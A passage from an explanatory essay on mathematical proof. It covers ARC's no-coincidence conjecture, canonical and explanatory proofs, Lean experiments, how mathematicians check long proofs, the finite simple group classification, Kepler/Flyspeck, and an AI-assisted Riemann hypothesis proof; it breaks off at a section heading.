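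For a random circuit, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. If the outputs behave like random strings, each of the 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros has about a 1 in 2^*n* chance of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The chance that none of these inputs gives such an output is about *e*^(−2^*n*), which is about 1 in 10^445 for *n* = 10. Some circuits have the property for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

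The conjecture is that there is a verifier, a program *V* that runs in polynomial time and takes a circuit *C* and an advice string as input, such that:

- For every circuit *C* with property *P*, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no such advice string exists.

The post suggests random circuits with *n*² layers. Each layer has *n* gates, each chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. The Center had first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could test those by trying a few random inputs. A typical circuit violates *P* on only about one in 2^*n* of the relevant inputs, so finding a violation by sampling would take around 10^30 attempts for *n* = 100.

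The advice need not be a proof, because the verifier may also accept some circuits that lack *P*. Consider a circuit that leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible structure. The same estimate gives this circuit about a 37% chance of having *P*. Pointing out the untouched bits explains why *P* is no longer surprising, but it doesn't prove that *P* holds. If the verifier could never accept a circuit without *P*, the advice would be a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. The Center suspects that its weaker conjecture, if true, cannot be proved in ZFC, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has *P* by chance.

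The Center wants such explanations for neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a random one, and the Center hopes to explain this from the network's internal structure. It would then use the explanation to estimate how often the network will fail in rare cases, or to detect when it is working in an unusual way. Programs would use the explanation, so people would not need to understand it. Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations might still be unreadable.

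The project grew out of earlier work on heuristic arguments, which reach an estimate by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Dyson's calculation is an example. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to make such arguments precise in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Aaronson describes the results so far as unsatisfying and expects the Center to agree. For instance, it is still unclear how to formalise the reason for betting at even odds that the 10^100th digit of π is not a 5.

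### Replies and progress

One difficulty is deciding which coincidences are outrageous enough to need a reason. Jacob Hilton of the Center proposes comparing how unlikely a coincidence is with the number of bits needed to describe it. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen, and they need no explanation.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a March 2025 reply, shows that under an extra assumption the 99% can be raised as close as one likes to the proportion of circuits that lack *P*, though the verifier may become much slower. The reply's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but notes that a refutation should be very hard to find because it would prove NP ≠ coNP. Neyman reports that in experiments, the small circuits with property *P* had an obvious structure that explained it. Small circuits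 may be a poor guide, though, because they have little room for complicated structure.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step from circuits towards neural networks. They asked when a network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, since otherwise a pattern in the outputs would not be surprising. They found that the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its input, must be nonlinear and average to zero over normally distributed inputs.

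ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with 0, does not qualify because it makes the outputs for different inputs more alike as the network gets deeper. Subtracting ReLU's average value, about 0.4, prevents this. For such networks, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new version of *P*, in which no input in a chosen set gives an output whose values are all negative. Their calculation uses an approximation for very wide networks and covers only random networks, not trained ones.

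The Alignment Research Center itself turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this goal, and its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports a method that achieves it for a simple type of network, on average over random weights.

Trained networks are harder to explain because training adds structure, which must be found before it can serve as advice. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can extract more information from its code than from its inputs and outputs. So a short explanation might exist but be impossible to find in the finished network. The Center hopes to avoid this by recording structure as it appears during training. But its researchers do not yet fully understand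 a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and the post calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag".

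## Is there a best or canonical form of a proof?

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 unsolved problems in mathematics. His notebooks contain a draft of a 24th, which the historian Rüdiger Thiele found in 2000. In the note, which Thiele translates in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*, Hilbert asks for criteria of simplicity, or for a proof that certain proofs are as simple as possible. He adds, "Under a given set of conditions there can be but one simplest proof."

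Hilbert gave no argument for this, but he suggested breaking proofs into elementary operations and counting them to decide which proof of Pythagoras's theorem is simplest. The French mathematician Émile Lemoine had done something similar in 1888, when he reduced ruler-and-compass constructions to five basic operations and scored each construction by how many it used. Nobody knows for certain why he left the problem out. Thiele doubts that Hilbert was just short of time, and thinks the study of proofs as mathematical objects was still too new. Hilbert mentioned the question again in a 1917 talk.

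In the note, Hilbert also wanted to take two proofs of a theorem and either derive each from the other or find out exactly which different assumptions they use. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) points out that most accounts overlook this second problem of when two proofs are essentially the same.

Paul Erdős, whose discrepancy problem had both a huge proof and a readable one, had a more playful version of Hilbert's idea. He liked to say that God keeps a Book with the perfect proof of every theorem. In 1998 Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler published a human approximation, *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Its first chapter gives six proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Three of them are useful for comparison:

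- **Euclid:** Multiply all the primes in any finite list and add 1. Dividing the result by a prime in the list leaves remainder 1, so its prime factors are all missing from the list.
- **Goldbach (1730):** No two of the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257, 65,537 and so on, each of the form 2^(2^*n*) + 1, share a prime factor. Each one therefore supplies a new prime.
- **Furstenberg (1955):** Call a set of whole numbers open if it is a union of arithmetic progressions that run forever in both directions, and closed if the numbers outside it form an open set. The multiples of any prime form a closed set, and finitely many closed sets together make a closed set. With finitely many primes, the numbers that have a prime factor would form a closed set, so the remaining numbers, 1 and −1, would form an open one. But a non-empty open set is infinite.

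### The shortest formal proof

In a fixed formal theory, every theorem has a shortest proof. If several tie, we can take the first in alphabetical order. This gives the single simplest proof that Hilbert described, but only if we take "a given set of conditions" to include the axioms, the language, the rules and any library that the proof may cite.

Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, wrote 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, including these four proofs about primes:

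| Proof | Tokens in the script | Definitions and lemmas it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Furstenberg's | 869 | 5,842 |
| Euclid's, written out | 211 | 5,435 |
| Citing Mathlib's own version of the theorem | 56 | 3,667 |
| Citing the fact that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … has no finite total | 50 | 16,247 |

The last script is the shortest because Mathlib already contains the hard part, a proof that the sum of 1/*p* over all primes *p* is infinite. If there were only finitely many primes, the sum would be finite. But Nikolaou found that Mathlib's proof relies on there being infinitely many primes, through a technical lemma. This isn't circular, because the library proves that there are infinitely many primes first, by a version of Euclid's argument. The shortest script, once unpacked, therefore contains Euclid's proof and a great deal more.

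Automation can similarly shorten the script a person writes while lengthening the proof term that Lean builds from it. Nikolaou's proof of the formula for 1 + 2 + … + *n* takes 32 tokens with the tactic `ring`, which does algebra automatically, and 72 with every step justified by hand. The proof term has 862 parts in the first case and 201 in the second.

Even in a fixed system, length is only one way to measure simplicity. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) notes that researchers usually count inference steps, but suggests also considering how many separate paths lead from the axioms to the conclusion and how large the formulas become. A proof could do well on one measure and badly on another. For propositional logic, an optimal proof system, if one exists, would make the length of the shortest proof depend less on the choice of rules, but would fix that length only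 up to a polynomial.

### The most compressed description

Another approach is to measure a proof by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A long proof with a simple pattern would then count as simple. But this measure captures almost none of a proof's difficulty.

Take a theorem *S*, and let *P* be its shortest proof, or the first in alphabetical order if several tie.

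1. The search program from the Busy Beaver argument prints *P* when given *S*. It has some fixed length *c*, whatever the statement is.
2. Give it the output of the shortest program that prints *S*. Together, the two programs print *P*, so *K*(*P*) ≤ *K*(*S*) + *c*.
3. In the other direction, *S* is the last line of *P*. A short program can print *P* and keep only that line, so *K*(*S*) ≤ *K*(*P*) + *d* for another constant *d*.

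The first proof of a theorem that a systematic search finds contains essentially the same amount of information as the theorem, even if the proof would fill the universe. This follows from a general rule, stated in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), that a computation adds at most a constant to the complexity of its input. Other proofs can contain more information because they can include arbitrary choices and detours.

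But nobody could unpack such a description. Thiele cites an estimate that a computer the size of the universe, running since the Big Bang, could have carried out between 10^120 and 10^160 operations. Even 10^160 operations would be too few to check every string of 123 symbols from a 20-symbol alphabet, at one operation per string. A formal proof of 1,000 symbols, about half a page, is one of roughly 10^1301 strings of its length. Searching only through valid steps leaves fewer possibilities, but just two options at each of 1,000 steps still give about 10^301 paths.

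The measure also fails to meet Hilbert's demand for a proof of simplicity. To prove that a description is the shortest possible, a theory must prove that the complexity is at least the description's length. By Chaitin's theorem, each sound theory has a fixed limit above which it cannot prove such a bound. As *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) explains, we can only approach the complexity from above. We run more and more short programs for longer and longer, and keep the shortest that has printed the right string so far.

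In the 1970s Leonid Levin defined a measure, *Kt*, that also counts running time. If a program of *b* bits prints a string in *t* steps, its score is *b* + log₂ *t*, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. The string's *Kt* is the lowest score of any program that prints it. In the earlier example, a proof of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 20, writing the proof out in full takes about 4,320 bits, plus a few for the time needed to print it. The search program is much shorter, but it has to try about 20^1000 strings, and the logarithm of that number is also about 4,320, so blind search scores no better than writing the proof out. By this measure, a proof is simple only if it has a pattern that a program can use quickly, or if a short hint makes the search much faster.

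This gives a more useful idea of a compressed proof: a sketch that a particular prover can complete within a given time. If one prover can do everything another can, at least as fast, then any sketch that works for the weaker prover also works for the stronger one. The stronger prover's shortest sketch is therefore at most as long as the weaker one's, and it may be much shorter.

Faster hardware does little to shorten the sketch a prover needs. A prover can replace the last *k* bits of a sketch by trying all 2^*k* possibilities, which takes up to 2^*k* times as long. A machine a million times faster can therefore do without about 20 bits, or fewer than five symbols. Better methods and libraries can shorten the sketch far more. The `ring` tactic, for example, replaces a page of algebra with one word. In the experiments on Boolos's inference, people had to supply only two definitions before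 a program found a complete proof.

A proof in a journal is also a sketch, written for readers with a certain training. As provers improve, the shortest sketch that a machine needs may shrink to a few words, from which most people would learn nothing. The best sketch for a person must include whatever that person cannot quickly work out.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, is roughly the time that a program close to the shortest possible length needs to produce an object. A million zeros and the results of a million coin tosses are both shallow, because the shortest program for each runs quickly. The first proof of a hard theorem is deep if its only short descriptions are programs that search for a long time. This fits the intuition that a proof is valuable because it saves readers the search. But depth doesn't identify a best proof, since a needlessly difficult proof can also be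 deep.

### When two proofs are the same

Hilbert's second problem suggests a different kind of canonical proof. If we could say when two proofs are the same, we might pick a standard form for each group of identical proofs, just as we write both 2/4 and 3/6 as 1/2.

The best-known proposal is a conjecture that Dag Prawitz published in 1971 and credited to Per Martin-Löf. A formal proof can contain detours, such as proving "*A* and *B*" and then using only *A*. A proof without detours is in normal form. Prawitz conjectured that two formal proofs represent the same proof exactly when removing detours, or putting them back, turns one into the other. Došen's *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* compares this conjecture to Church's thesis, which identifies computable functions with those that a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove either claim, because each equates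 an informal idea with a precise one. But the conjecture fits well with independent work on programming languages and algebra, at least for part of intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.

At about the same time, Joachim Lambek proposed another test, which counts two proofs as different if they generalise differently. For example, we can infer *p* from "*p* and *p*" by taking either the first *p* or the second. If we change the assumption to "*p* and *q*", the first inference gives *p* and the second gives *q*, so Lambek's test counts them as different. The normal-form test agrees, because removing detours cannot turn one inference into the other. But Došen shows that the two tests agree only for small fragments of logic. Some pairs of proofs have the same normal form although one generalises further than the other.

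Prawitz's proposal has drawn several other objections:

- Solomon Feferman objected that removing a detour can remove information. Someone may prove that every number has a property and then apply this to 7. The version without the detour proves it only for 7. Prawitz replied that a proof is the result of certain operations, not a collection of sentences.
- Lemmas are often the most informative part of a proof. Straßburger, in *The Problem of Proof Identity*, cites work showing that cut elimination, which removes the lemmas, turns Furstenberg's proof into Euclid's.
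- In classical logic, which most mathematicians use, the obvious extension of the proposal makes any two proofs of the same conclusion from the same assumption identical.

Nikolaou's experiments support part of the second objection. Each proof, run as a program on a finite list of primes, produces a prime missing from the list. For all 1,024 lists tested, Furstenberg's proof gave the same prime as Euclid's. For the list 2, 3, 5 and 7, both give 211, while Goldbach's gives 17. The agreement depends on which number one chooses in a step of Furstenberg's proof that doesn't specify one. With a different choice, Furstenberg's proof gives 13 for the list 2 and 3, while Euclid's gives 7.

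The experiments also show that the standard criteria for whether two proofs are the same work poorly for proofs that people write in Lean. Comparing normal forms separates too many proofs. For each of the three theorems, Nikolaou wrote the same argument in two ways, and the two versions never had the same normal form. Nikolaou removed detours only within each proof and did not unfold Mathlib's lemmas, because unfolding the whole library would have been infeasible. Lean's kernel separates too few proofs, because it treats all proofs of a theorem as equal, and it accepted all 70 pairs as identical.

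Combinatorial proofs avoid some of these problems by representing a proof as a diagram instead of a list of steps. *Proofs Without Syntax* (Hughes, 2004) defined them for propositional logic. The diagram has a point for each use of a variable, lines that match each variable with its negation, and arrows from each point to the part of the formula it comes from. If a proof uses an assumption twice, two points have arrows to the same part of the formula. Every tautology has such a diagram, and a computer can check one in polynomial time.

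Straßburger shows what this achieves with a formula that says, in effect, that *D* follows from four assumptions:

1. *A*
2. If *A* then *B*
3. Not *A*, or *C*
4. If *C* and *B*, then *D*

Straßburger gives five formal proofs that look unrelated. They are written in four notations and include a Coq script. Each proof uses *A* once to get *B* and once to get *C*, then combines *B* and *C* to get *D*. All five correspond to the same combinatorial proof. He concludes that two proofs in classical propositional logic are the same exactly when their combinatorial proofs are the same.

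Not everyone accepts this. *Canonical Proof nets for Classical Logic* (2012) finds that combinatorial proofs are abstract enough but fail two other requirements it sets for a good notion of proof. Hughes (2005), in *Classical logic = Fibred MLL*, showed that removing lemmas from combinatorial proofs in a different order can give a different result, so these proofs have no unique lemma-free form. Propositional logic is also far from ordinary mathematics, although Hughes (2019), in *First-order proofs without syntax*, extended the method to statements with "for all" and "there is". Straßburger had also asked how to treat the axioms of a particular subject, such as arithmetic, and whether the diagrams can capture the mathematical idea behind a proof.

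Nikolaou proposes measuring the distance between proofs instead of using a yes-or-no criterion. Of 19 measures, those that best matched Nikolaou's judgement compared the definitions and lemmas that two proofs depend on. By these measures, Furstenberg's proof is further from Euclid's than Goldbach's is. But the script that cites Mathlib's Euclid-style proof is also further away than Goldbach's, because the idea it shares with Euclid's proof is hidden in a lemma. Nikolaou has not yet compared the measures with other mathematicians' judgements, and recommends reporting several measures instead of a single number.

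Even a perfect criterion would give one standard form for Euclid's argument and another for Goldbach's, without determining which is the better proof.

### The most explanatory proof

Many mathematicians would say the best proof is the one that best explains why the theorem is true. Quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, is a good test because it has so many proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss found the first in 1796 and eventually had eight. Nikolaou mentions a catalogue by Franz Lemmermeyer that lists more than 200.

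The theorem concerns two different odd primes, *p* and *q*. We call *p* a square modulo *q* if some square number leaves the same remainder as *p* when divided by *q*. Either each prime is a square modulo the other or neither is, unless both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case exactly one is. For example, 11 is a square modulo 7, because 11 and 2² both leave remainder 4. But 7 is not a square modulo 11, since squares leave only the remainders 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9.

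Gauss's first proof was an induction with eight cases. It proves the theorem, but it is hard to see from it why the remainder 3 matters. Gotthold Eisenstein found a proof in the 1840s that makes this visible. For the primes 7 and 11, it goes as follows:

1. Draw the 15 points whose coordinates are whole numbers, from 1 to 3 across and from 1 to 5 up. These limits are (7 − 1)/2 and (11 − 1)/2.
2. Draw the line from the origin with slope 11/7. It misses all the points, with 1, 3 and 4 points below it in the three columns, or 8 in total. The other 7 are above it.
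3. By a lemma based on one of Gauss's, 11 is a square modulo 7 exactly when the number below the line is even, and 7 is a square modulo 11 exactly when the number above is even.
4. The total is odd, so one of the two numbers is even and the other is odd. The answers must be opposite.

In general there are (*p* − 1)/2 × (*q* − 1)/2 points. This product is odd only if both factors are odd, which happens exactly when both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. The picture also shows why the theorem treats *p* and *q* alike, since swapping them only turns the rectangle on its side. It makes less clear why squares are related to counting points, because that connection is made in the lemma.

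Another of Gauss's proofs of quadratic reciprocity uses complex numbers whose *p*th power is 1. For *p* = 5, let *z* be the first such number counterclockwise from 1 on the unit circle. Then *z* − *z*² − *z*³ + *z*⁴ = √5. The signs are positive for the powers 1 and 4, which are squares modulo 5, and negative for the other two. The same rule for *p* = 3 gives √−3. In general, the square of the sum is *p* if *p* leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and −*p* if it leaves remainder 3. This difference in sign is the source of the exception in the theorem, which follows from raising the sum to the power *q*. This proof needs more background than Eisenstein's, but replacing the signs with cube roots of 1 leads towards a similar law for cubes. Gauss kept looking for new proofs partly because he wanted a method that would also work for cubes and fourth powers.

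Emil Artin's reciprocity law of 1927 includes the laws for squares, cubes and higher powers as special cases. One could argue that the most general proof is the real explanation and that the others only verify a special case. The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed a related test in 1978. He held that an explanatory proof relies on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, and that changing the property in the proof produces related theorems. Gauss's sums seem to do well on this test. But proving Artin's law takes a long course in number theory, and a student who wants to know why the remainder 3 is special gets a faster answer from 15 points in a rectangle.

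Mathematicians don't seem to judge proofs on a single scale. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked mathematicians to choose a proof they knew and rate how well various adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four dimensions, which the researchers called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Ratings of a proof's beauty were almost unrelated to ratings of its simplicity.

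Hilbert's claim that there is only one simplest proof can therefore be true only if the conditions define "simplest". Fixing the theory and library determines which formal proof is shortest, and also fixing a prover and a time limit determines how short a sketch can be. A rule for when two proofs count as the same can eliminate differences of notation. But the choice between Eisenstein's rectangle and Gauss's sums as proofs of quadratic reciprocity still depends on what the reader already knows and wants to find out. Terence Tao's distinction between a result's first proof and its right proof is compatible with a theorem having several right proofs.

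## How long a proof can people read and check?

Mathematicians usually spend a day or two checking a research paper, and most don't check every line. Much longer proofs need many readers, who each take a part and trust one another for the rest. This has worked for some very long proofs, but parts can go unchecked without anyone noticing, and readers can give up.

### How mathematicians read

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates to judge whether six short arguments were valid proofs. Participants had no time limit, and cameras hidden in the screen recorded where they looked.

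| Argument | Claim | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If *n*² is divisible by 3, so is *n* | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Same claim | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Same claim | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Same claim | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | The integral of 1/*x* is ln(*x*) plus a constant | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4 | 0 | 8 |

All the mathematicians rejected arguments 1, 4 and 6, which contain clear mistakes. Argument 6, for example, assumes that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

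They disagreed about the other three. Argument 2 is that a number not divisible by 3 has the form 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2, and that its square leaves remainder 1 in both cases. Five of the 12 still rejected it. One of them thought that the author had most of the necessary parts but had put them in the wrong order. Argument 5 takes a limit that depends on properties of the number *e*, and one mathematician objected that it was unclear how the author defined *e* and the logarithm.

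The mathematicians looked from one line to another about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In argument 6, the mathematicians went back most often where a line needed a reason that the text didn't give. Inglis and Alcock infer that the mathematicians were working out these missing reasons. If so, a reader has to reconstruct part of a proof to check it, which helps explain why checking is slow.

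Twelve people are too few to show how often experts disagree, so Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about a single calculus argument. They again found substantial disagreement, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised, which suggests that they had different standards and had not simply missed a mistake. In *Mathematical proof* (2016), the abstract of a talk, the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto argues that the data do not support the stronger conclusion that there is probably no objective standard of proof.

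Mathematicians' disagreements about whether a proof is valid may mostly concern unusual arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid, but no such consensus about a visual argument or one that used a computer.

Research papers are much longer than these test arguments. For *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018), Inglis and Alcock recorded ten mathematicians each reading a paper they had already planned to read. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the readers took 17 to 65 minutes. In an earlier survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof before reading it line by line. But none of the ten skimmed by the researchers' test, which was whether they looked ahead to the last third of the paper during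 the first third of their reading time.

Inglis and Alcock suggest that the whole session may have been what mathematicians call a skim, with slower reading to come later. The instructions were to read as if writing a short review, which requires understanding the paper but not checking it. That difference may not matter much, because Panse, Alcock and Inglis found almost no difference in eye movements between reading to check and reading to understand (*Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, 2018).

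### What referees check

Mathematics journals ask at least one expert, called a referee, to check a paper before they publish it. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, nearly all journal editors, and collected over 100 referee reports. The interviewees spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, though one described 50 hours as not unusual. One referee wrote of reading 53 dense pages over several months. Because the work takes so long, most journals ask only one referee to check a paper's correctness.

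Referees rarely read every line with equal care. They look for the overall structure, then focus on the steps that seem new, difficult or suspicious. One interviewee might open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier work on the problem that the hard part must be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent and believed the rest.

This saves time, but a mistake can go unnoticed in a step that the author and the referee both find plausible. Nick Katz, a referee of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, often emailed Wiles questions. Wiles could answer them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which took about a year to repair. Katz had missed the same flaw while attending Wiles's lectures on the proof.

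Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that serious mistakes are rare and that mathematicians usually find them when they try to use a result. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely.

There is little data on how many published papers contain errors. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport used reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist who read papers unusually carefully for the journal *Mathematical Reviews*. Of the 84 papers Bergman reviewed, Lamport counted 28 with a serious error, including 11 in which a stated result was false. Lamport had told audiences for years that about a third of papers contain false theorems. *Errors in Proofs* (2019) corrects this claim to say that about a third contain false theorems or faulty proofs.

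These figures come from one reviewer in one field, and Lamport had to judge which mistakes were serious. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and both times counted 17 papers with errors, but he settled one borderline case so that the totals would match.

### The time needed for 60,000 pages

The first version of the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released only as Lean code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument would fill about 60,000 pages. Levent Alpöge had first said over 250,000, a figure he later called a joke. He expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

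Suppose that one person reads for eight hours a day, 250 days a year:

| Pace | Time for 60,000 pages |
|---|---|
| 30 pages an hour | 1 year |
| 3 pages an hour | 10 years |
| 1 page an hour | 30 years |
| 1 page a day | 240 years |

At the first pace, a reader would finish a 30-page paper in an hour, with no time to check anything. The second allows ten hours for the same paper, which is typical of refereeing, but referees skip parts. One page an hour is more realistic for checking every step of a difficult argument. The referee who took several months over 53 pages was closer to a page a day, but presumably wasn't working on it full time.

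Sixty people could read 1,000 pages each in six months at a page an hour. But none of them would have read the whole argument, so it would still not be surveyable, which some philosophers require a proof to be. The team would also have to check that each part proves exactly what the other parts assume.

### The chance that a long argument has no errors

Suppose a proof has *n* steps, and each has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small.

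| Chance of error per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.0045% | less than 1 in 10^400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% |

At 20 steps a page, a 60,000-page argument has 1.2 million steps. For a 90% chance that all of them are right, the error rate must be below about 1 in 11 million steps. Lamport's data suggest that people make errors far more often than that. If 60,000 pages are like 2,000 papers of 30 pages, and each paper has a two-thirds chance of containing no serious error, the chance that none of the 2,000 contains one is about 1 in 10^352.

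This calculation concerns the proof as written, and a theorem can be true even if its proof contains a mistake. In 17 of the 28 faulty papers in Lamport's count, Bergman found an error in a proof but reported no false result. Someone may be able to repair such a proof without changing the theorem.

The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad asks how ordinary proofs can be reliable when a formal proof is so long and a single wrong step makes it invalid. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, defends the common view that an informal proof is correct only if a corresponding formal proof exists. He argues that mathematicians write and organise proofs in ways that make them much sturdier than a long chain of steps:

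- **They limit what each step depends on.** A lemma with a clear statement lets a reader check its proof without thinking about the rest of the paper. A general lemma also removes details that don't matter and could cause confusion.
- **They make errors easy to notice.** Mathematicians try a claim on examples, compare it with similar results and use it in new settings. A false lemma is likely to lead to a visibly false result somewhere.
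- **They build in redundancy.** A second proof, a picture or a different method can support the same conclusion. A mistake in one proof of quadratic reciprocity, for example, would not cast doubt on the theorem, because it has so many others.

Passing several independent tests can quickly reduce the chance that a lemma is false. Suppose a lemma has a 1% chance of being false, and each of three independent tests would expose 90% of false lemmas. If the lemma passes all three, the chance that it is false falls to about 1 in 100,000.

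Real tests are less independent than this. Two readers with the same training may skip the same step because both find it obvious. Errors can also spread from one paper to another. Eight of the first 51 papers in Lamport's data had false results, and two of those eight were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors.

In *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, a reply to Avigad, the philosopher Brendan Larvor accepts that Avigad's strategies work but argues that they are equally compatible with rival accounts, on which an informal proof doesn't depend on a formal one for its correctness. On either view, the strategies help only if people use them, so a new argument that nobody has read or used has not yet passed most of these tests.

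### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and reversed. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

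The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 journal articles by about 100 mathematicians, mostly from 1955 onwards. At a page an hour, reading it would take five to seven and a half years of full-time work. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein proposed a plan dividing the remaining work into 16 parts, and he kept track of who was working on what.

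Much of this knowledge never appeared in print. Greiffenhagen cites the historian Alma Steingart, who found that many results circulated through personal and often informal communication. Specialists expected the articles to contain local errors, and the whole community was responsible for telling these apart from serious ones. This worked as long as enough people understood the methods and knew which parts were finished.

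In the early 1980s, Gorenstein announced that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. But it relied on Geoffrey Mason's work on quasithin groups, which are, roughly speaking, the small cases in one half of the proof. Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages but never published it, and it turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved this part by a different route and published their proof in 2004, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages. Mathematicians had by then been citing the theorem for about 20 years, though its proof was incomplete.

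Mathematicians later found a smaller gap. The original proof had left out a case because of an old miscalculation about one of the sporadic groups, and Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon supplied the missing case in 2008. Neither repair added a group to the list. This fits Avigad's view that a theorem can survive mistakes in its proof, but nobody could have known that the list was complete until the gaps were filled.

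Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had meanwhile begun a second-generation proof, which they expected to take about 5,000 pages. It can be shorter because its authors know the final list of groups and can plan a single argument around it. The mathematicians who wrote the first proof often worked separately and repeated one another's work. The first volume of the new proof appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and the tenth in 2023. The new proof uses Aschbacher and Smith's volumes for the quasithin case.

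The authors also have limited time, because many of the people who created the original proof have retired or died. Few younger mathematicians have learned its methods, partly because solving the main problem left less research to do. Specialists worry that if the last experts are gone before the new proof is finished, the original articles will still exist but nobody will know how they fit together or how to repair a new gap.

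### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, which he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. The text reduces the problem to a finite list of possible arrangements around a sphere, and the programs show that none of them leads to a denser packing.

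*Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who held seminars on the proof and worked on it for about four years. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they would never be able to, because they had run out of energy. The referees had not calculated the 99% from an error rate.

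More referees would not have solved the problem of checking Hales's proof. They could have divided the text between them, but the calculations were too long to follow by hand. To check the programs, they would have had to confirm that the code did what the text claimed, and then trust the computer that ran it. The proof of the four-colour theorem had raised the same difficulty in 1976. The *Annals* published a shortened version of Hales's proof in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006.

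Hales had already started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, in 2003, and thought it might take 20 years of work. He first reorganised the argument to make it easier to formalise, and in 2010 he and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original. The team announced the finished proof in August 2014 and published an account of it in 2017 under 22 names. They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and verifying one group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

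Flyspeck's contributors also divided the work, but they did not have to read one another's proofs. Each could take a lemma whose exact statement the team had already agreed on. The proof assistants checked each lemma's proof and ensured that later proofs used the lemma only as stated. In either proof assistant, a missing case like the quasithin groups would have left the theorem visibly unproved.

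## What does a machine check establish, and where can it fail?

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work. In November 2026, mathematicians and programmers checked a far longer formal proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, in about a day, without reading it. If the software works correctly, such a check shows that one exact formal statement follows from the proof assistant's axioms. It settles the question people had in mind only if that statement expresses the question correctly.

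### The Riemann proof

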